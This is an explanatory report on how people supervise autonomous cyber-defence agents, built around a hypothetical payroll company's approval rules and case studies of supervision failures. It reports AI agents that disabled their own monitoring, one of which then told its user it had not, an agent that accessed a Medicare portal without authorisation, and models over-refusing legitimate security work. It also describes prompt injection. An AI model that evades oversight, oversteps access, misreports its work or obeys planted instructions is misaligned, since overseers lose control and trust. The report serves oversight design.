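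ASD and Anthropic are closer than this suggests. ASD addressed its August advice on approval mainly to individuals. In July it advised organisations to require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions and to increase autonomy only as confidence grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems an organisation depends on). Its engineers write that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, the classifier is "arguably a regression". ASD and Anthropic would both have the analyst approve the disconnection of a payroll server.

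Routine actions remain in dispute, and Anthropic has the better evidence on them, at least for coding agents. In a response titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not make people safe, but notes that 11% of planted commands got past the classifier and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

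Both sides agree on asking for approval when prompts are rare and the stakes are high, but neither has shown that people review well under those conditions. In Anthropic's February data, an AI model estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions. That would relieve fatigue, but the testers who missed the planted command early in their sessions were not yet tired. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to support reviewers, for example by rotating them and training them to notice their own fatigue. These measures are sensible, but a company would still need to find out whether they work.

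If approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking for this by recording how quickly people approve and how often they refuse, and by planting requests that are wrong, with the action blocked so that a mistaken approval does no damage. At the payroll company, the planted requests would be false alarms about the server.

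Under the costs assumed earlier, asking is worthwhile only if analysts approve fewer than five in eight of the planted false alarms, so the company can use that as the pass mark. Disconnecting the server without asking costs 16 on average. Asking costs 6 for the two-minute wait, plus 16 times the share of false alarms the analyst approves, assuming the analyst never refuses to disconnect the server during a real attack. If the analyst approved as many as Anthropic's testers did, asking would cost about 20, more than not asking. If the analyst approved only two in five, it would cost about 12.

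## How much autonomy do cyber defence systems have, and who supervises them?

The payroll company's figures assume an analyst who answers in two minutes, but security teams usually take far longer to deal with an alert. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) describes a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, conducted for Prophet Security, which sells AI to security operations centres. On average, an alert waited 55 minutes before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took another 75. The medians were 23 and about 45 minutes.

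Attackers often move quickly. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from an implied average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that data theft began within four minutes in another intrusion.

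Attackers may also be able to act without waiting for human approval. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a campaign against about thirty organisations in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical operations without human action, according to *ClawSentry* (2026). This estimate doesn't measure how fast the agents worked, but an attack can continue while its operator is away if the operator doesn't have to approve each step.

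Most of the delay in responding to an attack comes before anyone has to approve anything. Average breakout times are therefore a strong reason to automate the gathering and analysis of information, but a much weaker reason to remove human approval, even though vendors use such figures to argue that defensive systems must act without it. Suppose the payroll agent picks up the alert at once, gathers its evidence in three minutes and gets an answer to its approval request in two. The total of five minutes is well within the average breakout time, and only the fastest attacks leave no time for approval.

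The two sets of figures are also not directly comparable, because Kohgadai's averages cover ordinary alerts, most of which are harmless, and teams presumably pick up the alarming ones sooner.

The better argument for autonomy may be that many alerts are never investigated. Kohgadai's respondents left about 28% uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored later proved to matter. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, cites another vendor, Dropzone AI, which puts the uninvestigated share at 55%. The estimates differ widely, but for these alerts the alternative to an imperfect agent is no investigation.

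### What the systems may do alone

*COHORT* (2026) sorts defensive agents into four kinds: scripted, planning-based, trained by reinforcement learning, and built on language models.

A scripted system follows a fixed sequence of actions without human approval. One example is the Red Canary function that cuts an infected computer off from the network. People supervise such a system mainly by writing and testing the script in advance. Its behaviour is predictable, but it will treat the payroll server on payday like any other machine unless the script's author wrote an exception.

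A planning-based agent keeps a model of the network and works out which actions would achieve its goal. The most ambitious design of this general type is the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defence Agent, for which a NATO research group published a reference architecture in 2018. The agent would run on military vehicles and networks, where it would identify what was happening, plan a response, carry it out, cooperate with other agents and learn from the result. The group expected an enemy to disrupt communications, so the agent might have to quarantine or delete software on its own. A human controller could observe and redirect it when a connection existed, but the group accepted that there would often be none. The architecture is only a blueprint, so it provides no evidence of how often such an agent would be right. The case for letting the agent act alone is also stronger than in the payroll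 company's situation, because the company can telephone its analyst.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions many times and rewarding good results. Nobody can do that safely on a working network, so researchers use simulators. The best known is CybORG, which Australian defence researchers released in 2021. It is used for a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. In the second challenge, the defender protects a network of 13 machines. On each turn it can monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove malicious software, set up a decoy or restore a machine from a clean copy.

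The defender can only lose points. Each turn, it loses 0.1 points for every user's machine and 1 point for every server that the attacker fully controls. It loses 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the main operational server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine, because this interrupts the people using it. Restoring one user's machine therefore loses as many points as leaving the intruder there for ten turns, and is worth doing mainly to keep the intruder from reaching the servers.

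The agent may take any of these actions without human approval. People supervise it by setting the scoring, which they have to get right before training starts. An agent trained with these penalties would not learn to treat payday differently, because the penalty for losing the server is the same at every hour.

Myles Foley and colleagues won the first challenge with three agents. The contest had two scripted attackers. One had the network's layout and headed straight for the operational server, and the other explored as it went. The team trained a specialist agent against each attacker, and a controller that identified the attacker and chose the matching specialist. This was a good solution to the contest, but an intruder on a live network need not behave like either script. Live systems also produce late or missing logs, and restoring a machine can fail halfway. *COHORT* describes agents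 trained this way as opaque and difficult to transfer to other environments. A high CAGE score is evidence that an agent has learned to play that game well, but the payroll company would need separate evidence before letting it restore real servers.

Agents built on language models start with general knowledge, so they do not need thousands of practice attacks on a copy of a company's network. They can read alerts, search logs and explain what they find. Security teams mostly let them do this alone. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) lists blocking internet addresses and updating blacklists among the more active tasks that teams give them.

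There is little public evidence on how accurate these systems are in live use. Among Kohgadai's respondents who use AI, 30% say its verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, and 44% say they match 70% to 89% of the time. At the median load of about 100 alerts a day, a 90% match rate would mean about ten disagreements a day, though the analyst will be wrong in some of them.

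A language model may also refuse to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Telling a model that it was authorised to do the work seemed to make refusals more likely. A person can rephrase a refused request, but the paper warns that an agent might leave the system exposed and report the task complete. This is a prediction, because the researchers studied requests made by people, not agents. The payroll company can guard against it with little effort by having the agent's log distinguish "found no malware" from "did not examine the file".

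The most impressive results without human help come from repairing software before anyone attacks it. In the final of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, which banned human involvement, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for most of them. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats these results as proof that some security work can run unsupervised. They are good evidence for work where a machine can test its answer before using it, but the payroll agent cannot test whether an attack is real before disconnecting the server.

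### Attackers' agents and defenders' agents

Researchers give offensive agents far more autonomy than defensive ones. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) graded 82 systems from the research literature by how much they do without human approval.

| Level | What the system does | Offensive systems (47) | Defensive systems (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only recommends | 0 | 5 (14%) |
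| 1 | Assists a human operator | 3 (6%) | 15 (43%) |
| 2 | Does parts of the work alone, but needs approval at critical points | 5 (11%) | 10 (29%) |
| 3 | Plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 (83%) | 5 (14%) |

At least one of the five defensive systems at the top level of autonomy works on threat intelligence, which involves reading about attackers rather than containing attacks. The share of systems that contain attacks without human help is therefore below 14%. Shahriar and colleagues also found 27 papers on detecting attacks but only six on responding to them. They attribute the scarcity of fully autonomous response to the risk of interrupting an organisation's work by quarantining a machine or cutting its connection.

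The levels grade a system's authority, so the comparison is weak evidence of which side has the more capable AI. Offensive agents often run in closed test environments, where crashing a server does no harm. The survey also covers research prototypes, not the tools that criminals or companies use. But outside the laboratory, too, mistakes do more harm to defenders. If a criminal's agent crashes a payroll server, the criminal may lose one victim, while a defender's agent that does the same leaves its own employer's staff unpaid.

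### Two scales for security

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the six autonomy levels used for cars to security tools. A tool's level depends on which of four tasks it can do by itself: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and mitigating them.

- At Level 0 people have no tools at all, which is practically impossible.
- At Level 1 they make every decision but use tools.
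- At Level 2 AI helps them plan.
- At Level 3 the system also scans and exploits in well-defined situations.
- At Level 4 it adds mitigation, with some human oversight.
- At Level 5 it does all four in every situation with no human intervention.

Mayoral-Vilches wrote the scale to stop companies from calling their products autonomous when people still check the results. One company said its penetration tester, a program that looks for ways to break into systems, needed no human input, but the company's security team had reviewed the findings before submitting them. On this scale, a system is not Level 5 if a person can veto any of its actions, and Mayoral-Vilches puts current systems at Levels 3 and 4.

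The scale is useful against that kind of advertising but hard to apply to defence systems. The payroll agent mitigates attacks and never exploits anything, so it has no obvious level. Levels 4 and 5 also include the same four tasks and differ in how much humans are involved, while the lower levels differ mostly in capability.

Ghanem's scale grades the authority to take a particular action. At L0 a person acts, and at L1 the machine only advises. L2, L3 and L4 put people in, on and out of the loop, and at L3 the machine must also stay within pre-authorised limits. The highest level that an action may have depends on five properties:

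1. **Consequence:** how bad a mistake would be.
2. **Reversibility:** whether, and how fast, someone can undo it.
3. **Time-criticality:** whether a competent person has time to review it.
4. **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the machine can check it.
5. **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information behind it.

Ghanem offers a way to measure independence between a machine and its checker, the coincident-failure ratio:

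ρ = (checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors) / (checker's miss rate on errors planted independently)

A ratio of 1 means the checker is as good at catching this machine's errors as any others. If a second AI model misses 10% of planted errors but 40% of the payroll agent's, the ratio is 4, and the two probably tend to miss the same kinds of errors. The company should then give little weight to the second model's agreement with the agent.

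Under these rules, the agent may block an internet address at L3 if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine at L3 if the company has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise only at L2. Setting levels by action is more useful to the payroll company than giving its agent a single level, because the company can see what it needs to build before granting more authority.

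But two of the rules cause problems in practice. At L2, a person must form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. That would reduce automation bias, but an agent that asks to disconnect the payroll server has already revealed its recommendation. To follow the rule, the agent would have to show the analyst the file changes and the login before asking what to do.

The other problem arises when an action is too risky for L3 and nobody is available to approve it. Ghanem says the machine may not take the action, so any ransomware on the payroll server would keep running until someone wakes up.

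### What security teams actually allow

Surveys from 2026 found that few teams let AI act freely, but their other findings mostly differ. Darktrace, another security vendor, surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in late 2025 for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Of these respondents, 14% said that AI in their security operations centre could act independently, including taking some steps to fix a problem, 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it could only recommend actions.

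Kohgadai's survey suggests much more autonomy. In it, 30% of respondents let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically and another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones, making 43% in total. A further 44% had AI recommend actions for a person to carry out, 13% limited it to reading and sorting alerts, and nobody let it work entirely unsupervised. The surveys were months apart, but their wording probably explains part of the difference between this 43% and the other survey's 14%. A team that lets AI close duplicate alerts could truthfully say both that it automates low-risk actions and that AI takes no independent steps to fix anything.

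Other surveys add to the confusion:

- Only 25% of security teams actively use AI agents for defence, according to Palmer's report of a survey by the company Flashpoint. A respondent explained the reluctance by saying that a confidently wrong agent "is worse than one that's slow".
- In a survey by the training organisation SANS, 39% of practitioners used AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 63% had seen significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier.
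- Torq (2026), which sells security automation, found that 92% of respondents were confident in AI for containment while 37% used it for that. Only 3% wanted a person to approve everything.

Most of these figures come from vendors, and Bromiley also works for one, Prophet Security. No survey included a check of what the respondents' systems were permitted to do. The surveys are reasonable evidence that human approval remains common for consequential actions, but they don't reliably show exactly what share of teams no longer require it.

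Security chiefs, who set the limits on an AI's autonomy, also describe those limits differently from the analysts who work within them. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Just 5% of the officers said it could only make recommendations, compared with 27% of the analysts. The two groups did not necessarily work for the same organisations, which may explain part of the gap. A company could easily check for such a gap by separately asking its head of security and its night analyst what the agent will do if nobody answers.

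Analysts usually supervise cyber defence systems. Among Kohgadai's respondents who use AI, 57% require a person to review every verdict before closing the alert, and 40% have senior analysts check a sample. But a lot of AI use has no formal supervisor. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In many of the remaining cases, individual analysts use AI on their own initiative, without consistent checks.

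### The case for caution

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) advised organisations to give AI agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer it to a person.

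The agencies worry about manipulation as well as mistakes. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, and use the agent's permissions against its owner. In one example from the guidance, an agent with broad permission to install updates is asked to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it destroys evidence by doing both. Manipulation is a particularly serious danger for a defensive agent because its job is to read material that intruders have left behind.

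Australia's own advice from July is more encouraging about defence. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) thinks agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders if organisations use them appropriately. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and make sure people can review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary.

Ghanem argues that requiring approval for every urgent action would be a pretence, and that organisations would soon drop it. The alternative is pre-authorised limits, which Ghanem would apply only to reversible actions. The agencies also want to grade actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so they and Ghanem largely agree about an agent that gathers evidence about an alert. They disagree about the payroll server. It is unclear whether a limit agreed weeks earlier would count as "prior human approval" under the agencies' guidance,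 but the guidance recommends approval checkpoints for high-impact actions, which suggests that it would not.

The agencies are right that people should set the limits and that an agent exposed to attackers deserves less trust than its test accuracy might suggest. Their advice that agents stop and ask is less convincing for an agent fighting ransomware. They wrote it for agents of every kind, including ones that approve purchases and answer customers, and most of those can safely wait for a reply.

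### Four pre-authorised limits

Pre-authorised limits are the usual compromise, and they are only as good as their details. The payroll company might agree the following limits, to take effect on 1 January 2027:

| Action | What the agent may do | Can someone undo it? | Worst harm | Who approves | Limit expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrich an alert with more evidence | Search internal records at any time | Nothing on the network changes, but nobody can recall data sent outside | The agent leaks wage records, or a planted instruction makes it dismiss a real attack | Head of security, in advance | 31 December 2027 |
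| Isolate a laptop | Isolate up to five an hour without asking | Yes, remotely within minutes, if the security software keeps its own connection | A false alarm cuts off many staff, or the analyst | Head of security, in advance; the analyst reviews each case afterwards | 30 June 2027 |
| Disable an administrator's account | Suspend one account, then call the analyst; never touch the emergency account | Yes, if another administrator can log in | The person who could stop the attack is locked out | Heads of security and IT, in advance; the analyst decides when to restore it | 31 March 2027 |
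| Disconnect the payroll server | Ask first, and act after 12 minutes without an answer, except from 05:30 to 06:00 | Yes, if the company has tested reconnection and enough time remains before six | Staff go unpaid, or the company loses its payroll records by waiting | The analyst, each time; heads of security and finance approve the 12-minute rule in advance | 31 January 2027 |

Ghanem allows agents to enrich alerts and rank them by importance at L4. But L4 requires that attackers have little influence over the agent's information, and an intruder can write text into the logs the agent reads, so L3 would be safer by Ghanem's own rule. Ranking needs particular care because, in a team that never reaches a quarter of its alerts, putting an alert at the bottom of the list is much the same as dismissing it. The company should therefore have someone check a sample of the lowest-ranked alerts.

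Isolating one laptop does little damage, but the agent also needs a limit on how many it can isolate. If a faulty update made every laptop look infected, an agent isolating one a second would cut off 300 people in five minutes. The cap of five an hour prevents that, but in a real outbreak it also leaves the sixth infected laptop connected until someone responds, so the analyst needs a quick way to raise the cap.

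Suspending an administrator's account is easy to reverse only if someone else still has the power to restore it. An intruder could make the real administrators look suspicious so that the agent locks them out. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a May 2026 SANS research paper, examines this kind of manipulation and calls for safeguards that consider an account's privileges. An emergency account is one such safeguard, provided that the agent is technically unable to disable it.

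An account suspension should not expire automatically. Automatic expiry works well for a blocked internet address because it lifts mistaken blocks without anyone having to act. But if a suspended account were restored after half an hour because nobody had answered, an intruder might regain access to it.

The payroll server is the only row where the agent asks first, and the hardest to reconcile with outside advice. On a strict reading of the Five Eyes guidance, the agent should never disconnect the server without an answer. Ghanem would allow it only if the company had tested automatic restoration. The earlier cost estimates favour disconnecting it eventually if nobody answers. The company could avoid most of the conflict by paying a second person to be on call. The 12-minute rule would then apply only when both people failed to answer, and the heads of security and finance would have to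 accept in writing that this departs from the guidance.

The expiry dates make people review the limits after the network, the staff or the AI model has changed. The payroll limit expires first because it carries the most risk, and a month includes one payday to learn from. When a limit expires, the agent should go back to asking for permission. This is dangerous for the payroll server because if nobody renews its limit by 31 January, the agent will wait all night for an answer on 1 February. The company should remind both heads of department a week before the limit expires, and prevent the agent from renewing it.

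## Under what conditions has supervision failed in real operations?

No real attack has yet tested the payroll company's limits. Armies, airlines and technology companies have had comparable plans, and some of those plans' failures are well documented. Official investigators examined the missile and car cases below, as well as an airliner whose pilots regained control. CrowdStrike and OpenAI mostly investigated themselves, so outsiders have had less chance to check their accounts.

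### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at apparent threats. During the invasion of Iraq, the software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US units in the campaign. The other nine were successful attacks on real ballistic missiles.

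The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Such a design makes sense under heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to consider each target. In Iraq, however, nine ballistic missiles threatened the defended areas in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, but there were so few missiles to fire at that these made up two of its 11 targets. The payroll agent has the same problem, because harmless alerts greatly outnumber attacks.

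Patriot crews see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2003, they had few ways to check those conclusions. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, but the board found that this equipment had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone".

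A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They had authority to fire in self-defence. They could also have held their fire, but the information they had gave them no good reason to do so.

Patriot crews' training made them less likely to look for the system's mistakes. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached operators' training or procedures. An Army inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had atrophied. The designers had left crews to deal with whatever the software could not handle, and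 had paid little attention to what those tasks would be or whether people could do them.

Afterwards the board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, and the Army developed new software to address many of the faults. But a crew with full authority would probably still have fired if it had seen the same icon on the screen. The board also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between systems, and training on confusing scenarios, which would have given a crew reasons not to fire.

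### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

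| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Is still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the woman as a bicycle | Is still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Is still looking down |
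| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a classification long enough to predict movement, the predicted path ran along the next lane, as a car's or a cyclist's would, but she was walking across the road.

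Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to respond to an emergency that the car had detected but had not yet alerted her to.

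The operator would have had enough time to stop if she had been watching the road. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 45 mph. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 73 feet. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered another 99 feet and stopped with about 70 feet to spare. By the time the operator looked up, the car was only about 60 feet away and could not have stopped in time even if she had braked instantly. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have been able to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

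The operator had full authority over the car and could take control just by braking or steering. Her employer had removed most of the other safeguards. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it turned off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It also rarely checked the recordings to see whether operators were paying attention.

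After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also made the factory-fitted safety systems available during automated driving. It changed its own software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB found that Arizona still had no safety-focused process for approving automated-vehicle tests.

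### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers' machines a small file of new detection rules. According to its root-cause analysis, published that August, one rule required Falcon to examine 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have accessed, and the computer crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, and those affected included airlines, hospitals and banks.

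CrowdStrike's staff had no obvious warning. Similar rules had worked since March, but only because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to look for it. An automated checker passed the new file because it also assumed there were 21 inputs. The company relied on that check and the earlier successes when it released the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing at startup. Staff at the affected organisations generally had to start each computer in a safe mode and delete the file by hand.

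Those organisations also had less authority over updates than some may have realised. Customers could run an older version of Falcon and let others discover the faults in the latest one, but that setting did not cover the rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines first and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, corrected the checker and given customers more control over when they receive rule files.

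Falcon was following fixed procedures that night, so this was a failure of automation more than of autonomy. The same failure could happen at a company that runs identical AI agents on all its machines and updates them together. The payroll company's cap on isolating laptops serves the same purpose as staged release.

### OpenAI's agents, 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

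OpenAI ran the agent and presumably could have stopped it, but there is no sign that anyone there knew about the breach at the time. The company had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It took another 29 days to inform Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, which it did by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 am, and the agency's security team first dealt with it almost 36 hours later. There was an alert when an OpenAI agent got online in September, but in June people could only investigate afterwards.

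In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer also apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures. The Australian government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

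In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing software. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages during a different part of its work, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts too. The other removed a monitor while moving a program to a new setting, then told its user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

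A supervisor who relies on an alert cannot easily tell whether silence means nothing is wrong or the alert is off. The second agent also gave its user a false answer, so asking it directly would not have helped. OpenAI discovered both cases, so the weakened monitoring was not its only source of information. The company has not given enough detail to show how long people had to respond in either case or whether the agents did any harm in the meantime.

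OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). The company does not yet know whether the agents were being overzealous or have a tendency to evade monitoring. The cause affects what training or instructions might help, but in either case a company can protect itself by denying agents permission to change their own monitoring. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder to disable. The payroll agent should not be able to edit its logs or turn off the message telling the analyst that the agent is about to disconnect a server.

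### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over manually. About two minutes later, the flight-control computers acted on a false reading and pushed the nose down sharply. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and within three minutes it dived again, less steeply. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report.

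The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft took up to two seconds to respond because the computers were still commanding the dive. He then brought it back under control. After the second dive, the flight-control system switched to a backup mode without the automatic protections that had pushed the nose down. The crew landed at a remote airfield about 50 minutes after the first dive.

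The pilots did not know what was wrong with the computers. They were getting false warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast, and the faulty unit gave no indication of its fault. But the captain knew what to do without a diagnosis, because he could feel the dive, see the horizon, and use a control that directly opposed the dive. The Patriot crews had no comparable view of the aircraft they were firing at.

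The Qantas captain was also already flying the aircraft, because the autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the dive, whereas Uber's operator got her alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The Qantas pilots knew who was flying and who was dealing with the fault messages, and they had trained for years to fly by hand. Most importantly, they had enough height to recover. At 600 feet, the aircraft would have hit the ground before recovering from a dive like the first one.

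The investigators called the crew's response timely and appropriate, but it did not prevent the injuries. Airbus changed how the flight-control computers handle such readings and gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit.

### Six conditions for failure

The cases suggest six conditions that make supervision fail. The table lists the two kinds of incident at OpenAI separately because supervision failed differently in each.

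| Condition | Patriot | Uber | CrowdStrike | Medicare portal | Weakened monitoring | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Yes | Only after the alert | Yes, for customers | No, nobody was aware of it | Unclear | Briefly |
| Hidden machine state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rare failures | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Unclear division of duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
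| Harm that spreads before anyone can stop it | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A machine able to alter its own supervision | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Hidden machine state was present in every case, including Qantas Flight 72, where the pilots recovered control, so it makes supervision harder but does not always cause it to fail. The same is true of rare failures. The captain of Flight 72 can hardly have expected the failure, because investigators found only one event like it in more than 28 million hours of flying by that family of aircraft. The Qantas case differs from the others mainly in how duties were divided, and in that the pilots had enough height and a working control to make up for what they did not know.

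Unclear duties were the most common of the problems that the Qantas crew did not have. The Patriot crews were responsible for whatever the software couldn't handle, but they didn't know what that was. Uber left the operator to deal with an emergency while the car's software suppressed its alert. CrowdStrike's customers controlled one kind of update but not the other. After the Medicare breach, a warning about a government system sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day. In each case, people at one organisation could reasonably have assumed that a person or machine elsewhere was handling the problem.

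Only one case here supports each of the last two conditions, but how they cause harm is easy to understand. An analyst on duty can do little to limit a fault that reaches every machine at once. And an analyst may see no reason to press a working stop button if the agent has turned off the warning.

How long a supervisor has to respond also depends on when they learn of the problem. In Tempe, the system detected the hazard 5.6 seconds before impact but alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before. A company can often give its supervisors more time by alerting them earlier, without slowing the machine.

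Accidents show how supervision can fail but not how often, because a supervisor who corrects a machine's mistake may leave no record. Hawley's figures include both successful and mistaken Patriot engagements, which is unusual, but they do not show how often crews rejected a wrong classification. Even Flight 72 might have received much less attention if all the passengers had been wearing seat belts. To estimate how well its supervision works, the payroll company needs to record every time the agent was wrong and someone had a chance to intervene, including the times the analyst cancelled a mistaken disconnection.

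### Who takes the blame

After such failures, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the machine, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 as its main examples.

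The Uber case looks like another. In 2019, a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only one to face criminal punishment for the death, although the NTSB concluded that several failures by her employer had contributed to it.

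But the operator had more control than Elish's idea assumes. She could have stopped the car by touching the brake, she knew that watching the road was her job, and she had time to act. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages, but either way she was not watching the road. It is therefore hard to argue that she bore no responsibility.

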